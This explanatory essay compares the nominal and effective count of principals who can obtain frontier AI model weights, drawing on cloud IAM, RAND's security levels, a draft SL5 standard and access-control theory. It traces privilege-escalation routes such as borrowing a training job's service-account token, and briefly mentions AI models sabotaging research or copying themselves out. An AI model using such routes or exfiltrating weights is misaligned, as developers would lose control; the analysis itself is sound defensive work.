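# Counting who can actually obtain frontier model weights

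## Access on paper and access in fact

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A language model consists of its weights, which hold nearly everything it has learned, and its architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them. Developers store the weights in files, which run to terabytes for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models to themselves and sell access to the models over the internet. The models run on the companies' servers, so customers get answers without receiving the weights.

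A thief who copies the weights gets almost everything of value. The research organisation RAND (2024), which interviewed some thirty security and AI specialists about protecting weights, explains that producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and technical know-how, while using them takes only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. Training GPT-4, a model from 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, whereas RAND put the cost of running a model at well under a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway.

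A developer also cannot enforce its rules on a stolen copy. It can refuse a customer's request, watch for misuse and close accounts, but these measures do not affect a copy on somebody else's machines. The developer cannot recall that copy either, so one successful theft is enough for it to lose control over how the weights are used.

The number of people with access to model weights matters because an adversary can bribe, threaten or mislead any of them. RAND notes that the adversary can pose as whoever the employee would most like to help. An outsider who takes over an employee's account also gains that employee's access. RAND therefore treats reducing the number of people with authorised access as a defence against both dangers, though its experts disagreed sharply about how low the number should go. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and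 colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar aim, to limit the number of people who can "unilaterally access model weights".

RAND's phrase refers to people with *authorised* access, while the DeepMind phrase refers to people who *can* get access. The difference matters because someone who isn't on the list of authorised people may still be able to get the file, depending on how the computers are set up.

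### Principals, groups, roles and permissions

Suppose a company keeps its payroll file in cloud storage. Whenever anyone tries to open the file, the provider's identity and access management (IAM) system checks whether they are allowed to. *How IAM works*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes this process. Each request specifies the principal making it, the action and the resource. A principal is any identity that can hold permissions, whether a person's account or a program's. The system then checks the policies, which are documents that spell out permissions, and allows the request only if at least one policy allows it and none forbids it.

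Suppose three people in the finance department need to read the payroll file. An administrator could name each of them in the storage bucket's policy, but it is usually easier to create a group, give the group permission to read the bucket, and add the three people to it. When somebody joins the department, the administrator adds them to the group and, as Google Cloud points out, doesn't need to update the policy. But the policy no longer shows who can read the file, so anyone who wants to know has to look up the group's members.

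Roles are a further layer, and Google and Amazon use the word differently. In Google's cloud, a role is a named set of permissions, such as Editor, which lets its holder read and modify the resources in a project. In Amazon's cloud, a role is an identity that a person or program takes on using temporary credentials.

The program that pays the salaries each month runs with no human present, so it needs its own identity. This is a machine identity, which Google Cloud calls a service account. It has no password and belongs to no particular employee. Google stresses that a service account is both a principal and a resource. This one is a principal because it can read the payroll bucket, and a resource because other people and programs can hold permissions over it. Most of the trouble comes from those permissions.

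### Two steps to the weights

Suppose a storage bucket holds model weights. Its access policy names a group of three researchers and a training job's service account, so the official list has four entries. Dana, an engineer who maintains the machines used for training, is not on the list, so the storage system would deny Dana's request for the file.

But Dana can log in to the machine that runs the training job, and so can run code as the job's service account. On Google's cloud, a program on such a machine gets its credentials by requesting a token from a built-in service. Google Cloud warns that by default any process on the machine can request one, even a process running under the least privileged user. Dana can then use the token to read the bucket. The storage system treats the request as coming from the training job, which is on the list, and returns the weights.

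Dana needs the login for ordinary maintenance and has not guessed a password or exploited a software flaw. Every permission works as its designers intended. Google says that a service account with full access to a sensitive bucket is "effectively as valuable as" the bucket. The access log may name only the service account, so nobody can find everyone like Dana by checking the log to see who has opened the file.

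Logging in is one of many routes to the weights. If the training job fetches its code from a repository, someone who can change the repository can make the job read the weights for them. Some administrators have no permission to read a resource but can rewrite the policy that controls access to it. Google Cloud offers a standard role of this kind, and there are sensible reasons to use it. The manager of the researchers' group can give someone access by approving them as a member. An especially broad route exists in Kubernetes, an open-source system that much of the computing industry uses to run programs across many machines. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that permission to start a job in one partition of the system implicitly carries the access of every service account in that partition. The same guide describes a permission labelled "get" that sounds as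 if it only allows looking at something, but in one setting lets its holder run commands inside other people's jobs.

The routes can also be longer than two steps. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes a case with three service accounts, in which A can obtain credentials for C because A has a certain permission over B and B has one over C, even though nobody granted A any permission over C. Some routes exist on purpose. The experts whom RAND interviewed described "break glass" access, which lets certain people in operations or legal departments reach sensitive material, sometimes with all the encryption keys, in an emergency or for compliance. RAND found this particularly worrying, partly because some of the people who have this access know little about computers and are easier targets.

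The list still has some value, because Dana knows from it that reading the weights is forbidden, and most engineers will respect that. But it is no help against an outsider who has taken over Dana's account, or against a Dana who has changed sides, and these are the two cases that made the number of people worth limiting. Organisations can also close the gap at particular points. Google has a login system that admits a person to a machine only if that person also has permission to use the service account attached to it, so somebody who lacks the permission cannot take Dana's route. The gap therefore depends on configuration, and anyone counting access has to inspect how the systems are set up.

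### The permission graph and the two counts

Access is easier to trace on a permission graph, which has a dot for every principal and every resource, and an arrow from one dot to another whenever the first can control or read the second. Dana can run code as the training job's service account, so an arrow runs from Dana to that account, and another runs from the account to the weights. Each move along an arrow is a control step. Resetting a colleague's password or joining a group would also be a control step. A chain of steps that ends in access to the weights is an attack path, and the weights are reachable from Dana if at least one such path exists, even if Dana has never thought of using it.

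SpecterOps' *(Why) IAM demands an #AttackGraph First Approach* (2025) argues that security teams should start from such a graph. It says that a team that lists its administrators, prunes the list and puts time limits on what remains will wrongly think the work is complete, because an attacker cares less about who the administrators are than about how few steps it takes to reach someone who can act like one. SpecterOps sells software that draws these graphs, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Google and Kubernetes describe the same kinds of step in guidance on their own products, and they have little reason to invent them.

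The nominal count is the number of principals officially authorised to access the weights, which is four in the example. The effective count is the number of principals that could obtain the weights directly or through a chain of control steps. It includes those four, Dana, and the manager of the researchers' group, for a total of six without yet considering the code repository. If ten more engineers get Dana's login rights, the effective count rises by ten but the nominal count stays at four. If two researchers are removed from the official list but can still log in to the training machine, the nominal count falls by half and the effective count stays the same.

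Cloud providers use the word "effective" in a narrower sense, which can cause confusion. AWS (2025) announced a tool that examines all the relevant policies together and lists the users and roles with access to a chosen resource. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says that the tool identifies the "total effective permissions" of a principal, meaning the permissions that remain after every applicable policy is taken into account. This improves on an old list compiled by hand, because it can catch a forgotten user whose access comes from a combination of two policies. But it covers only each principal's own permissions, so the list would include the training job and omit Dana, whose own permissions do not include reading the bucket. The tool finds the last step of each access path, and somebody still has to trace the earlier steps.

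The effective count also depends on the counting rule. Whoever counts has to decide whether an engineer with three accounts counts once or three times, whether a path of nine steps counts, and whether a step can rely on a stolen password or an undiscovered software flaw. If every imaginable flaw is allowed, nearly everyone can reach everything and the number is useless, so a count of this kind normally covers permissions and leaves flaws to other methods. Another decision is whether to include people who need someone else's help. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. An engineer then cannot tamper with the training code alone but could do it with a willing colleague. The smallest number of people who must act together on a given route is its coalition size, which is one in the DeepMind aim because the aim uses the word "unilaterally".

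### Four things that people call access

The last part of the rule specifies which kind of access counts. "Has access to the model" can mean very different things, and RAND's benchmarks are useful because they distinguish four of them.

Querying the model is the weakest. The user sends text and receives text, as any paying customer can.

Running code alongside the weights gives a researcher more freedom. In one of RAND's designs, a server that holds the weights accepts any code an approved researcher uploads but limits output to a rate so low that copying all the weights would take many years. The protection depends on this limit. RAND gives the example of a harmless-looking program that returns one weight, chosen by its position in the list. If a researcher could run it enough times with no limit on output, it would return all of them.

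Reading the weights means opening the file itself. On ordinary cloud storage, anyone who can read a file can save it elsewhere, and RAND says that direct read access makes copying trivial. Preventing people who can read the weights from saving them elsewhere takes deliberate effort. For example, RAND describes an isolated network where engineers may read the weights freely, but on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

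Developers sometimes need to copy the weights to a new location for legitimate reasons, such as setting up another data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy.

A route belongs in the effective count only if it ends in obtaining the weights, which means holding a usable copy outside the developer's control. The count therefore includes Dana but not a customer who can only send queries. An attacker can use a model's answers to train an imitation, or sometimes to work out part of the weights, and RAND lists both among the ways of stealing a model. These attacks need their own defences, but they are left out of the count because a permission graph does not show which customers could manage them, and including every customer would make the count uninformative about the developer's staff.

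The count excludes a researcher behind a strict output limit but includes an engineer who can change the limit. This is consistent with RAND's classification of any code or configuration that affects the system's security as sensitive. Someone who can fetch an encrypted backup is counted only if they can also reach the key. "Usable" weights must also include imperfect copies, because RAND warns that a model often works decently after compression to four bits per weight, and that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

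Four kinds of evidence bear on how far apart the two counts are. Mathematical results on access control can establish whether any program could answer the reachability question for every possible system, but not what a given company's graph looks like. Tests in artificial environments, where the builders planted the paths, can show what search tools find and what they miss. Measurements in working organisations can show how common such paths are, but an ordinary company may differ a great deal from an AI developer. AI developers' disclosures and security incidents are the most direct evidence about access to the weights, but developers choose much of what they disclose, and an incident shows that one path existed without revealing how many others did.

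## Limits that experts and standards have proposed

To guard against insiders, RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* suggests letting at most 100 people run code of their choice next to the weights under a strict output limit, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. RAND offers these caps as guidance for security teams and says that its benchmarks are not a compliance standard.

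### How RAND reached its benchmarks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were six national security specialists from government, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND used the interviews and published material to list 38 ways an attacker might steal weights. The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method, and debated the estimates in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND describes the scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

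Each class of attacker has a matching security level (SL). RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. It then revised the lists with the experts, looking for compromises where they disagreed. Each level includes all the measures from lower levels, so the SL3 caps also apply at SL4 and SL5.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Resources RAND assumes, at most | Rule on access to the weights |
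|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Relevant groups of employees only |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Relevant employees, including the whole relevant development team |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Caps of 100, 50 and 20 people |
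| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Adds a ban on anyone working with the system alone |

The caps first appear at SL3 because SL2 does not try to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious threat, so the interviews are decent evidence for limiting access but much weaker evidence for the particular numbers. RAND shows no calculation for 100, 50 or 20, and experts can settle on 20 as a compromise without evidence that 10 would be too few or 40 too many.

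### How the caps work

The caps get tighter as copying gets easier, and ordinary queries to the model have no cap. RAND also says that everyone's access should expire unless it is periodically renewed, and that outside services should have no access.

For access behind an output limit, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a quota, such as one gigabyte a month, and setting a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. The number of accounts matters because they can divide the copying between them. If the weights take up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), one account using its whole quota would need 83 years to copy them, but 50 accounts working together would need 20 months. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because compressed or partial copies may work. At one tenth of the size, one account would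 need about eight years and 50 accounts would need two months.

RAND's example figures are hard to combine. RAND suggests elsewhere that total output per year should stay below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. Fifty accounts using their full quotas would output 600 gigabytes a year, which meets that limit only if the model is larger than 60 terabytes. A developer with a one-terabyte model would need much smaller quotas or far fewer accounts. It would also have to consider who controls the accounts, because an administrator who can reset all 50 passwords can combine the quotas without any researcher's help.

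### The dispute over the number

RAND's experts disagreed particularly about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some strongly asserted that the weights cannot be secure unless developers cut that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND does not report how many experts held each view.

The argument for a low number is that each additional person gives an attacker another target. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being successfully bribed, coerced or impersonated, and that these chances are independent. With *n* people, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 2% for 20 people, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is invented, and real attackers would look for the most vulnerable person rather than pick at random.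 But *n* should include everyone who could obtain the weights. If 1,000 people could obtain them and only 20 are on the official list, the risk is much closer to 63% than to 2%.

The argument against a low limit is that people need the weights to do their jobs. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows give full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. A developer that gave only 20 people this access would have to rebuild the tools or let fewer people do the research.

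RAND's partial solution is to give most people a narrower interface to the weights. A researcher who wants to adjust a model, for instance, may not need to read the weights file, so RAND proposes two functions. One accepts numerical inputs and returns the results from the model's final layer. The other accepts gradients, which are signals about how those results should change, and returns the corresponding gradients for the inputs. This approach suits weights because a developer can keep them in a few places, whereas the techniques behind AI progress, as RAND notes in a later report, are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

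RAND warns that if users can choose any loss function, the formula that scores a model's output during training, an engineer can easily use the scores to extract the weights. Someone therefore has to check these functions carefully. Limits on output are a second safeguard, but experts disagreed about them. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work.

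This second dispute undermines RAND's answer to the first. The cap of 100 is higher than the other two because output limits are supposed to stop those 100 people from taking the weights. If output limits don't work, all 100 should be counted as able to take the weights, and RAND's caps allow several times as many people as the low tens that some experts wanted.

Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, has since emphasised interfaces. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US government programme that would harden every interface to the weights, including those for insiders, against theft and against changes by one person acting alone. Nevo suggests limits on the rate of output, access through vetted software, and isolated networks for the most flexible work. The proposal does not cap the number of people with access.

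### What the caps leave unclear

A developer following RAND's caps would first have to decide whether to count people or accounts. RAND would cap output-limited access at 100 people but suggests limiting quotas for that access to 50 accounts. Since RAND also prohibits shared accounts, 50 accounts can serve at most 50 people, and the cap of 100 would never be reached.

A cap on people also leaves out software, such as training jobs and backup services, that may be able to copy the weights. A developer could have 20 authorised copiers and 2,000 machine identities with the same power and still be within the cap. Separately, from SL2 upwards, RAND expects the security team to track which "individuals, devices, services, roles, and processes" have access to what, and to remove permissions that nobody needs. This is a duty of least privilege, the principle that every person and program should have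 only the permissions its work requires. The duty could greatly reduce the number of machine identities with access, but it sets no maximum.

It is also unclear whether the caps apply to people authorised to access the weights or to everyone able to copy them. RAND's main text introduces the caps as a way of reducing the number of people with authorised access, but the appendix that contains the numbers limits "the ability to make copies of the weights" to 20 people. A developer could meet the first kind of cap by keeping its official list short, but to meet the second it would also have to count Dana, the engineer in the earlier example who can run code as the training job.

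RAND does not specify whether the caps apply per model or per company either. A company with five protected models could let 20 different people copy each one, or 100 people in total. That might be acceptable if the concern is one especially dangerous model, but a thief who would settle for any of the five could approach all 100. RAND also does not specify whether the 20 copiers are among the 50 people with direct access. If the three groups don't overlap, the caps allow 170 people. Because permissions expire and the developer renews them, a company could stay below 20 copiers on any given day while many more people held the permission over a year.

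The people who can change the system are a bigger omission. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes them in its definition of "sensitive interactions", which covers direct access to the weights, code that can access the weights, and any code or configuration files that affect the system's security. An engineer who can rewrite the training code falls under this definition even if they aren't on a list of authorised readers. RAND would restrict such interactions to relevant employees, require hardware security keys and record everything, but it doesn't say how many employees may have this access.

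The SL3 caps do not supply that number, because they apply to people who use the interfaces and people who make copies. For people who edit the interfaces' code, RAND relies on its two-person approval rule and a review by security staff. It stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example by forcing a change through or editing the files directly. These rules are meant to raise the coalition size to two, but they do not limit how many people could belong to the coalition. A group of 300 engineers with editing rights contains 44,850 possible pairs.

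Two approvals can come from a single attacker who controls several employees' devices. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect, because such an attacker could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. SL5 also rules out any alternative way to recover the encryption keys, even if losing a key means losing the data forever.

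### The SL5 draft standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies and specialists from government, wants to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), dates from March 2026.

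Under the draft, a developer would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. The highest level is for custodians of the weights. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to authorise critical operations on the weights. A separate framework document sets out the levels in detail, but the draft itself sets no cap on the number of people, including custodians.

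The draft does more to limit what each person can do. The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware would limit how quickly data could leave an enclave. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run inside, and interactive coding would be banned. These rules would block Dana's route, since logging in to a machine would no longer be enough to run new code on it. Anyone counting who has access would then have to look closely at who can approve and sign code.

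The strength of the two-person rule may also depend on how a company implements it. Thiergart and colleagues allow either an approval process in software or a cryptographic method in which each person knows only part of a secret. An engineer who can reconfigure the approval software may be able to remove the second approval, but changing a setting does not reveal the missing part of a cryptographic secret.

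The draft SL5 standard adds no least-privilege control, but this is weak evidence that the finished standard won't require one. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and it adds them to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that already includes least privilege. Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to require most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

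The draft treats machine identities unevenly. Inside an enclave, AI chips must prove their identity cryptographically, and the rule on signed code applies to software regardless of who started it. But the sensitivity levels are assigned to job positions, which AI agents do not hold. The draft describes a distinct form of insider threat from AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but it leaves measures specific to this threat for later versions. Until then, it would confine experiments that AI models run to restricted environments outside the enclaves.

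### Duties in law and company frameworks

Lawmakers have mostly described the protection they want without saying how many people may have access. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it sets no cap on access. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories should authorise only the software and people that need access to unreleased weights. This is in effect a least-privilege duty that covers machine identities as well as people.

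California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. It does not cap access or require least privilege, and it leaves developers to decide how to treat machine identities.

A company can also adopt RAND's levels in its own rules without adopting the caps. One version of a template safety framework from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls for security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals, including encryption of unreleased weights. RAND defines SL3 by the attackers a system should stop, and accepts that a company may meet that goal with measures other than those in its benchmark. A developer could therefore commit to the SL3 goal in good faith without ever adopting the limits of 100, 50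 and 20.

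## Theory: when can the question be answered at all?

The effective count is the number of principals (people or programs) that could ever obtain the weights. Deciding whether a given principal could is a case of what computer scientists call the safety problem. In 1976, three computer scientists proved that no program can solve this problem for every possible system. A program can still solve it quickly for some systems, including ones much like a company's permission graph, so the proof rules out less than people have often assumed.

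### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for every subject (a principal) and a column for every object (a resource or another principal). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In the example of Dana, the training job's cell for the weights contains "read", and Dana's is empty.

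People change the table by using their permissions, and Harrison and colleagues describe each kind of change as a command. A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, performs a series of operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, the command that lets a file's owner share it checks that the owner's cell contains "own" and then enters "read" in a friend's cell.

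The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that lacked it. Dana's empty cell does not settle this, because a few commands might add the right to it.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that under the 1976 definition a right leaks even if someone loses it and gets it back, so a researcher whose access expired and was renewed would make the system unsafe. They prefer to compare later tables with the starting one, and they separate questions about a right in general from questions about one subject, one object and one right. The effective count needs the specific kind, such as whether this person can come to read this file. Later papers had assumed that no program could answer that in general either, and Tripunitara and Li proved it.

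### Why no program can answer it for every system

The 1976 proof relies on Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that moves along the tape. A fixed list of rules determines what the head writes and where it moves next, depending on the symbol under it and the machine's current state. No program can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

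Harrison and colleagues show that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject at the head's position also holds a right that stands for the machine's state. Every rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the required state and symbol and replaces them with the new ones. If the head moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject.

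At most one command can run at any moment, so the changes to the permissions match the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. A program that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, which is impossible.

A search can still find a leak if there is one, by trying every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on. If there is no leak, the search may run forever. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes methods that first try the sequences most likely to end in a leak. Such a method can prove that someone has a route to the weights, but a route may still exist if it finds none.

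### Systems that a program can decide

The proof depends on commands that can create subjects without limit. If nobody can create anything, the number of possible tables is finite, and a program can in principle check them all. But even 10 subjects, 10 objects and three rights allow 2³⁰⁰ tables. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem without creation is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Because a company's storage is limited, the question can be answered in theory, but answering it may still be hard.

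Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. A new subject in such a system starts with no rights, because giving it some would take another operation. All new subjects are therefore alike, so the search needs to consider only one. They admit that these systems are not very realistic, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations.

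According to UC Davis' *April 7, 2017 Outline* (2017), a set of lecture notes, the question remains undecidable even if commands can only add things, never delete them, as long as each command may check two conditions. If each command checks at most one, a program can decide it.

These results do not show that ordinary permission systems are beyond analysis, a belief that Li and Tripunitara call a myth in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*. They studied a scheme by Graham and Denning in which owners decide who else may use their files, and gave an algorithm for analyzing it. The running time grows with the cube of the input size, so doubling the input makes it take about eight times as long, which is slow for a very large company but feasible. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, a Purdue University lecture, calls the 1976 model a largely failed attempt at a general tool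 for analysis because its commands are too low-level to represent real systems accurately. It quotes the security researcher Dorothy Denning, who recalled in 1999 that "nobody was quite sure what any of this really meant" for real systems.

Li and Tripunitara also correct Harrison and colleagues' advice to delete trustworthy subjects from the table before testing it. They keep trusted people in the system and assume only that these people start no changes themselves. Harrison and colleagues suggest deletion because an honest owner can always share a file, which would make every system look unsafe. But deletion would distort a count, because an attacker can gain access through an honest person's account. If a help-desk worker can reset an administrator's password, deleting the administrator also deletes the worker's route to the weights.

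### Taking and granting

The take-grant model avoids undecidability by fixing the rules in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) motivated the work in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* by observing that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways, so informal security arguments tend to miss something. Lipton and Snyder (1977) developed the theory for graphs in which every node can act in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*.

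The model is a graph whose arrows are labeled with rights, such as *read*. Two labels, *take* and *grant*, have special rules. If Dana has a *take* right over an account, Dana can acquire any right that the account has. For example, being able to run code as the training job is a *take* right over the job's account. If Dana has a *grant* right over an account, Dana can give it any right that Dana has. Subjects can also create new nodes, choosing which rights they hold over them, and can give up their own rights.

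Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, works through a short example of how these rules combine. Here it is with names added. Omar is a researcher who can read the weights. Fay, a project manager, has a grant right over Omar's account and so can give Omar permissions but cannot use his. Fay can still end up with read access:

1. Fay creates a group, with take and grant rights over it.
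2. Fay gives Omar a grant right over the group.
3. Omar gives the group the right to read the weights.
4. Fay takes that right from the group.

Fay got the right from Omar even though the only arrow between them was a grant arrow from Fay to Omar, which is for giving rights to Omar. This always works if both people cooperate. In a graph where every node can act, someone can acquire a right exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, links them to someone who has it.

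So a simple program can run the test. It starts from everyone who can read the weights, follows take and grant arrows in both directions, and marks each node it reaches. It handles each node and arrow at most a fixed number of times, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. People can create any number of new groups without complicating the test, because a new group can only help people already linked by a chain.

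Files, groups and other passive nodes cannot start a step, so they need more care. If two people can both take rights from a folder but neither can put any in, they cannot use it to pass rights to each other. Snyder gives conditions that rule out such false links, and checking them still takes linear time.

However, the take-grant model leaves out much of what companies do to control access. For example, its rules cannot require a colleague's approval. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can be used to find weaknesses in existing systems, but only with extensions.

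### Sharing, theft and conspiracy

The test above, which Snyder calls "can share", assumes that everyone cooperates. It describes theft poorly, because a thief usually cannot ask an authorised reader to hand over access.

Snyder therefore defines "can steal" so that the thief starts without the right and nobody who has it at the start may grant it to anyone. Everybody else can cooperate fully. The authorised readers can still help in other ways, because an attacker might trick them. For example, a reader might give the thief control of an assistant's account without realising that the assistant can act as the reader. Snyder proved that theft is possible only if the thief can acquire a take right over someone who already has access. This test also takes linear time.

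Snyder then finds the smallest number of people who have to act, using a second graph with a node for every subject. A subject's reach is the subject plus everything they can take from or grant to, directly or through a series of takes. A line joins two subjects if their reaches overlap at a point where they can pass a right between them. The shortest chain from the recipient to someone who has the right, or can take it from its holder, gives this number, which includes the recipient only if the recipient has to act. Building the graph means comparing every pair of subjects, so the work grows with the square of their number, but that is manageable for a few thousand employees.

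The three ideas give different counts even on a tiny graph. The only principals with official permission to read the weights are Omar and the training job. Dana has a take right over the training job. Eli, who runs another project, has a grant right over Dana's account, and Fay has one over Omar's. There are no other take or grant rights.

| Person | Right at the start | Can share? | Can steal? | People who must act |
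|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Take, over the training job | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Eli | Grant, over Dana | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Fay | Grant, over Omar | Yes | No | 2 |

Dana can take the right from the job without help. Eli needs Dana to take the right and pass it on through a new group. This counts as theft because Dana was not an authorised reader at the start. Fay needs Omar to hand over his own access, so Fay can get the right by sharing but not by theft. Including the two authorised readers, the effective count is five for sharing, four for theft and three for people or programs that can act alone. The nominal count is two in all three cases.

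The count of three is closest to Google DeepMind's aim of limiting unilateral access. The count for theft suits a developer that trusts its authorised readers but worries about everyone else. Neither count distinguishes two colluding employees from one outsider who has taken over both their accounts, because Snyder represents conspirators as nodes in a graph. A developer worried about such an outsider should probably look at the larger count.

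The count for sharing is of limited use because take and grant arrows show only how permissions can move, and a thief wants the information. If Omar is willing to help, he can copy the file and send it to anyone, including people with no take or grant rights. Bishop (1996), in *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, extends the theory to paths along which information can travel, and works out how many people must act to share it. Bishop also uses the result after a theft to narrow down who could have taken part. For weights, the model should therefore include places where an authorised reader or program routinely leaves copies, because anyone who can read those places can obtain the weights without permission to open the original.

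### Attackers who never lose access

Security researchers ran into a similar problem when they began generating attack graphs by computer. These graphs show how an intruder could move through a network, often by exploiting software flaws as well as permissions. Some early methods examined every combination of access that the intruder might have. With 40 permissions there are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and each extra permission doubles the number.

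In 2002 Paul Ammann and co-authors proposed assuming monotonicity, which means that attackers never lose access they have gained. An attacker can then gain at most 40 permissions, one after another. A program keeps a list of what the attacker has, adds whatever that makes possible, and stops when a full pass adds nothing. No step can block a later one, so the program never has to try the steps in a different order.

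Monotonicity makes the search fast only if the list of possible permissions is finite and reasonably short. The undecidable systems in the UC Davis notes are monotonic too, but their commands can keep creating new subjects.

The assumption is often wrong in detail. An employee who moves to another team may lose the old team's permissions, and an attack that crashes a server may end the attacker's access to it. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* criticises monotonic methods because they cannot represent some real situations. For a count of who can reach the weights, though, the error is usually safe. Ignoring the loss of permissions can add false routes but cannot hide real ones, as long as each step depends only on having certain permissions. If a step depends on something being absent, such as an alarm, the analyst has to treat switching off the alarm as a gain for the attacker,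 or the search will miss the route.

Removing the false routes can take a lot of computation. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied Next Generation Access Control, an American standard that lets administrators make two attributes mutually exclusive. A company might use this to stop one employee from both preparing and authorising paycheques. Tan and colleagues proved that finding a usable path is NP-complete when some arrows exclude others, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

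Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a search for a path. The puzzle is to decide whether the dots of a diagram can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. For each dot, the path reaches a junction with three branches, one for each colour, and follows one of them. If a line joins two dots, taking the red branch at one junction rules out the red branch at the other. The path can reach the end only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find such paths would also be a fast way to solve every puzzle of this kind.

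Tan and colleagues also give an algorithm that is much faster than trying every combination, but they found that ordinary groups of mutually exclusive attributes bring it close to its worst case. A developer might reasonably ignore the exclusions, get a fast count that is somewhat too high, and check the suspicious routes by hand. Some of those routes may be real anyway, because an employee who copies a password in one role can still have it after switching to another.

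### When the steps are uncertain

So far every arrow has been either present or absent. An analyst may instead want to give a step a 10% chance of working, perhaps because it relies on someone approving a fraudulent login request. The effective count then becomes an expected count, which is the sum, over all principals, of the probability that each can reach the weights.

Overlapping routes make those probabilities harder to work out. Suppose an engineer has two ways to log in to a machine, each with a 50% chance of working, and then needs one more step, also with a 50% chance, to reach the weights. The engineer gets in with probability 0.75 and reaches the weights with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Treating the two routes as independent, each with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, which is too high because both routes need the same last step.

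With three arrows the correction is easy. In general, the exact probability is a sum over every pattern of working and failing arrows, and 100 arrows have about 10³⁰ patterns. Leslie Valiant showed in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979) that the problem is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") covers counting all the solutions to a puzzle, whereas NP covers deciding whether one exists. An efficient exact method is thus unlikely to exist, even if every arrow has a 50% chance of working.

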